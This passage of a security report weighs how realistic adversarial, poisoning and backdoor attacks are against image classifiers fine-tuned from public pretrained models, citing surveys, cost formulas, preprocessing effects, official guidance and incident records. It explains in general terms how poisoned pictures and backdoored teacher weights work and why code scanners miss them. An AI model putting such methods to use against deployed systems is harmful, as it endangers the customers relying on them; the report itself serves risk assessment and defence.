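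"Unknown" means that the provider documents named here don't show whether the service meets the condition. A customer could easily check some of these entries. For example, one query shows whether a service returns confidence scores.

The next table compares these facts with what each kind of attack needs.

| Condition | Attacks that need it | Public model, trained by the customer | Google AutoML | Custom Vision and Custom Labels |
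|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker knows the teacher | Feature imitation, feature collision, single-feature attack | Often met, because few teachers are popular | Unknown | Unknown |
| Training changes the teacher little | The same attacks, and most backdoors in teachers | Met if the customer freezes most layers | Unknown | Unknown, but likely for Custom Vision |
| The attacker controls the exact input | Adversarial inputs | Depends on the application | Possible with direct access | Depends on the application |
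| The attacker can reach the training data | Poisoned pictures | Met if the customer gathers pictures from the public | The same | The same |
| The customer adopts an altered teacher | Backdoors in teachers | Possible | Possible if the altered model is in the customer's project or Google's own supply | Unknown |

### The case that real attackers won't bother

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security staff therefore haven't made defences against adversarial inputs a priority. A security company gave them data from a working detector of phishing sites, fake web pages that steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, and the researchers found decades-old tricks in a small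 part of the remainder.

Attackers can also use skill instead of calculation. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, two teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winning team needed 320 queries, and the third-placed team needed 608.

A working system may also contain much more than one model. In the slides for their 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers. The first layers block attacks at scale, such as repeated queries. The attacker has to get past every layer and doesn't see the result immediately, so trial and error is slow. However, the researchers' closing answer was "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question their title raises, whether real attackers compute gradients.

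In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could access in their projects.

| Situation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune models from third parties | 48.1% |
| Use no third-party models | 24.3% |
| Outsiders can send inputs and have the model (white-box) | 4.1% |
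| Outsiders can send inputs without having the model (black-box) | 34.6% |
| The public can access the training data | 6.6% |
| Outsiders can access the training data and send inputs | 4.7% |

The survey supports the view that researchers often assume attackers have more access than real systems allow. Most black-box attacks in the comparison needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. More allowed no queries, fewer than 100 or an unlimited number. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, which few respondents' projects would allow. Grosse and colleagues recruited people through social media, professional groups and personal contacts, and the survey covers AI projects in general, so the figures for image classifiers could be quite different.

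Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, add an argument about cost. A defence that makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs pays only if attacks are frequent or expensive enough. If an attack and an ordinary mistake cost the same, and the defended model handles attacks as well as other inputs, the break-even point is

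z = A · p,

where A is the undefended model's accuracy, z is the accuracy lost and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the defence is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.95 percentage points.

The defences tested on students stop only some attacks. If a defence lowers the attack success rate from s₀ to s₁, the condition becomes

c_a · p · (s₀ − s₁) > c_n · (1 − p) · z,

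where c_a is the cost of a successful attack and c_n is the cost of an ordinary mistake. Feature-distance retraining cut targeted success against the 2018 face student from 92.6% to 30.87%, and cost 2.86 points of accuracy. At equal costs, it would pay only if more than 4.4% of all pictures were attacks. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as a mistake, the threshold falls to about 0.046%, or one picture in 2,200. An app that names flowers has little reason to pay for this defence, but a face check that guards payments may need it.

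Even then, attackers may have an easier method. Raff and colleagues describe fraudsters who obtained $77 million by using stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese government face-recognition system for validating invoices. The fraudsters didn't need to calculate an adversarial input.

### What a public teacher changes

The argument that attackers choose the easiest method also applies when the teacher is public, and a public teacher makes gradients easy to compute. Feature imitation takes a few minutes on the attacker's own computer, and the student receives only the finished image, so rate limits and defenses that block repeated queries do little to stop it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the objection that real attackers can't see a deployed model's gradients, but it concerns systems that detect network intrusions.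 When a student keeps the teacher's layers frozen, an attacker can calculate most of what the attack needs from the teacher.

An attacker without gradients can also try random changes and keep the best, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out in response to the same objection. This would normally take more attempts than an attack that uses gradients.

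The survey's 4.1% figure for white-box access probably understates the exposure of student models. If outsiders have the teacher but not the student, a respondent would probably report that outsiders don't have the model, and the project would count as black-box. Grosse and colleagues don't report how many projects both fine-tune a third-party model and accept outsiders' inputs. If the two were independent, about 19% of projects would do both, given that 39.5% of respondents allowed queries. The true share could be anywhere from zero to 39.5%, and some of the third-party models may be private.

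Identifying the teacher model also takes few queries. The 2018 fingerprint test used 70 queries to check seven candidate teachers, and 28.8% of the respondents allowed at least 100 queries. Another 15.6% allowed fewer than 100, which may still be enough to check a smaller number of candidates.

The criticism of poisoning research applies less to the attacks on frozen features. In the dog-and-fish test, feature collision poisoned only about 0.06% of the training set. Outsiders can sometimes influence even a closed training set, because the customer may have filled it from public sources. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, 47.1% used no public data, but 10% took more than three-quarters of their data from public sources.

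Raff and colleagues accept that ImageNet-pretrained networks are easy to guess, but say that gray-box attacks succeed at most 33% of the time in realistic tests. The figure comes from *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), where the tests, as its title indicates, concern attackers who don't know the victim's data. It doesn't apply to an attacker who has the exact teacher, since feature imitation succeeded far more often against the frozen students in the 2018 vendor tests.

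They recommend retraining a model regularly, for example every quarter, so that prepared attacks stop working, but this protection is also weaker for student models. If the customer keeps the same frozen teacher and retrains only the final layer, most feature-imitation pictures should keep working, because the search that produced them never used that layer.

None of this makes an attack on an ordinary company likely. But Raff and colleagues consider it realistic that a hacker would compromise a company whose models other businesses build on in order to reach those businesses.

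### Cameras, compression and resizing

Most of the experiments on student models used digital pictures and gave the model the attacker's exact pixel values. Google's service makes this possible for anyone with direct access, because it accepts files up to 1.5 MB in formats such as PNG and BMP, which can preserve every pixel. An uncompressed colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels, the usual input size for InceptionV3, takes about 0.27 MB. But many applications photograph the subject themselves, or shrink and compress uploads before passing them to the model.

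Shrinking a picture can erase an alteration. If the attacker adds 8 to one pixel and subtracts 8 from its neighbour, an application that replaces the pair with their average removes the alteration, whereas adding 8 to both would survive. JPEG compression can also erase one, because it describes small blocks of a picture as combinations of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the strength of each. If the rounding step is 16 and a pattern was absent from the original, an added strength of 3 becomes 0, while an added strength of 9 becomes 16.

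An attacker who can guess how the image will be processed can include that processing in the search for an alteration, as with random dropout. The alteration then has to work under every likely combination of resizing, compression and camera effects, within the same limit on how much the image can change, which should make a close match harder.

The closest direct measurements come from the poisoning tests, where flipping the target picture had a large effect and JPEG compression had a much smaller one, except at the heaviest setting. These tests don't establish how often feature imitation would succeed through a camera.

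The evidence on physical attacks is also thin. Raff and colleagues discuss a printed patch, worn on a hat, meant to defeat face recognition. They note that it worked much less well on other recognition models. They also argue that cropping the picture could remove the patch, though they didn't measure this, and that a visible patch would attract attention, which is plausible at a staffed entrance. Another attack they discuss, on speaker verification, seemed to need a room of known size and a particular distance between the speaker and the microphone.

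### Official guidance on pretrained models

NIST's voluntary guidance, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), covers supply-chain attacks mainly under generative AI. The OECD's summary of the taxonomy lists them there, while the part on predictive AI covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Apostol Vassilev, the lead author, also placed supply-chain attacks among the generative-AI updates when he presented the 2025 edition. Cisco's summary gives open-source models and third-party data as examples of components that can introduce security problems.

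An image classifier can inherit a fault from its teacher model in the same way, so a developer who reads only the part on predictive AI could miss relevant advice. But NIST's model-poisoning category and the EU's cybersecurity rule cover this risk.

Raff and colleagues recommend digitally signing each picture together with its label, so that a customer can detect later changes to either. This wouldn't stop clean-label poisoning if the attacker altered the picture before the customer labelled and signed it. Similarly, a signature on a teacher's weights shows who released the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the original was free of backdoors.

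### The incident record

Two reviews contain no misclassification incident traced to a shared pretrained model. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident caused by adversarial inputs. Raff and colleagues later examined eight cases, mostly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE, and attributed none to a fault inherited from a pretrained model. They also found no black-box or gray-box poisoning cases.

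The closest case involved the antivirus product Cylance. Researchers reverse-engineered it and found text that, when added to malicious files, made the product classify them as harmless. This shows what can happen when a company distributes its model to users, but the weakness was in Cylance's own product.

Neither review covers 2026, and both depend on somebody noticing and reporting an attack. An owner who sees one wrong label may treat it as an ordinary mistake, especially if the altered picture looks normal. The lack of cases therefore suggests that such attacks aren't a common, recognised problem, but it is weaker evidence that nobody has tried one.

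Malicious code hidden in model files is a separate problem from backdoors in the weights. Such code can run when a customer loads the file, and it may steal data or take over the computer without changing any classification. These cases show that attackers use model downloads to reach victims, but they aren't evidence of backdoored weights. A scanner that looks only for harmful code would miss a backdoor in a teacher model's weights, because the weights are numbers, not code.
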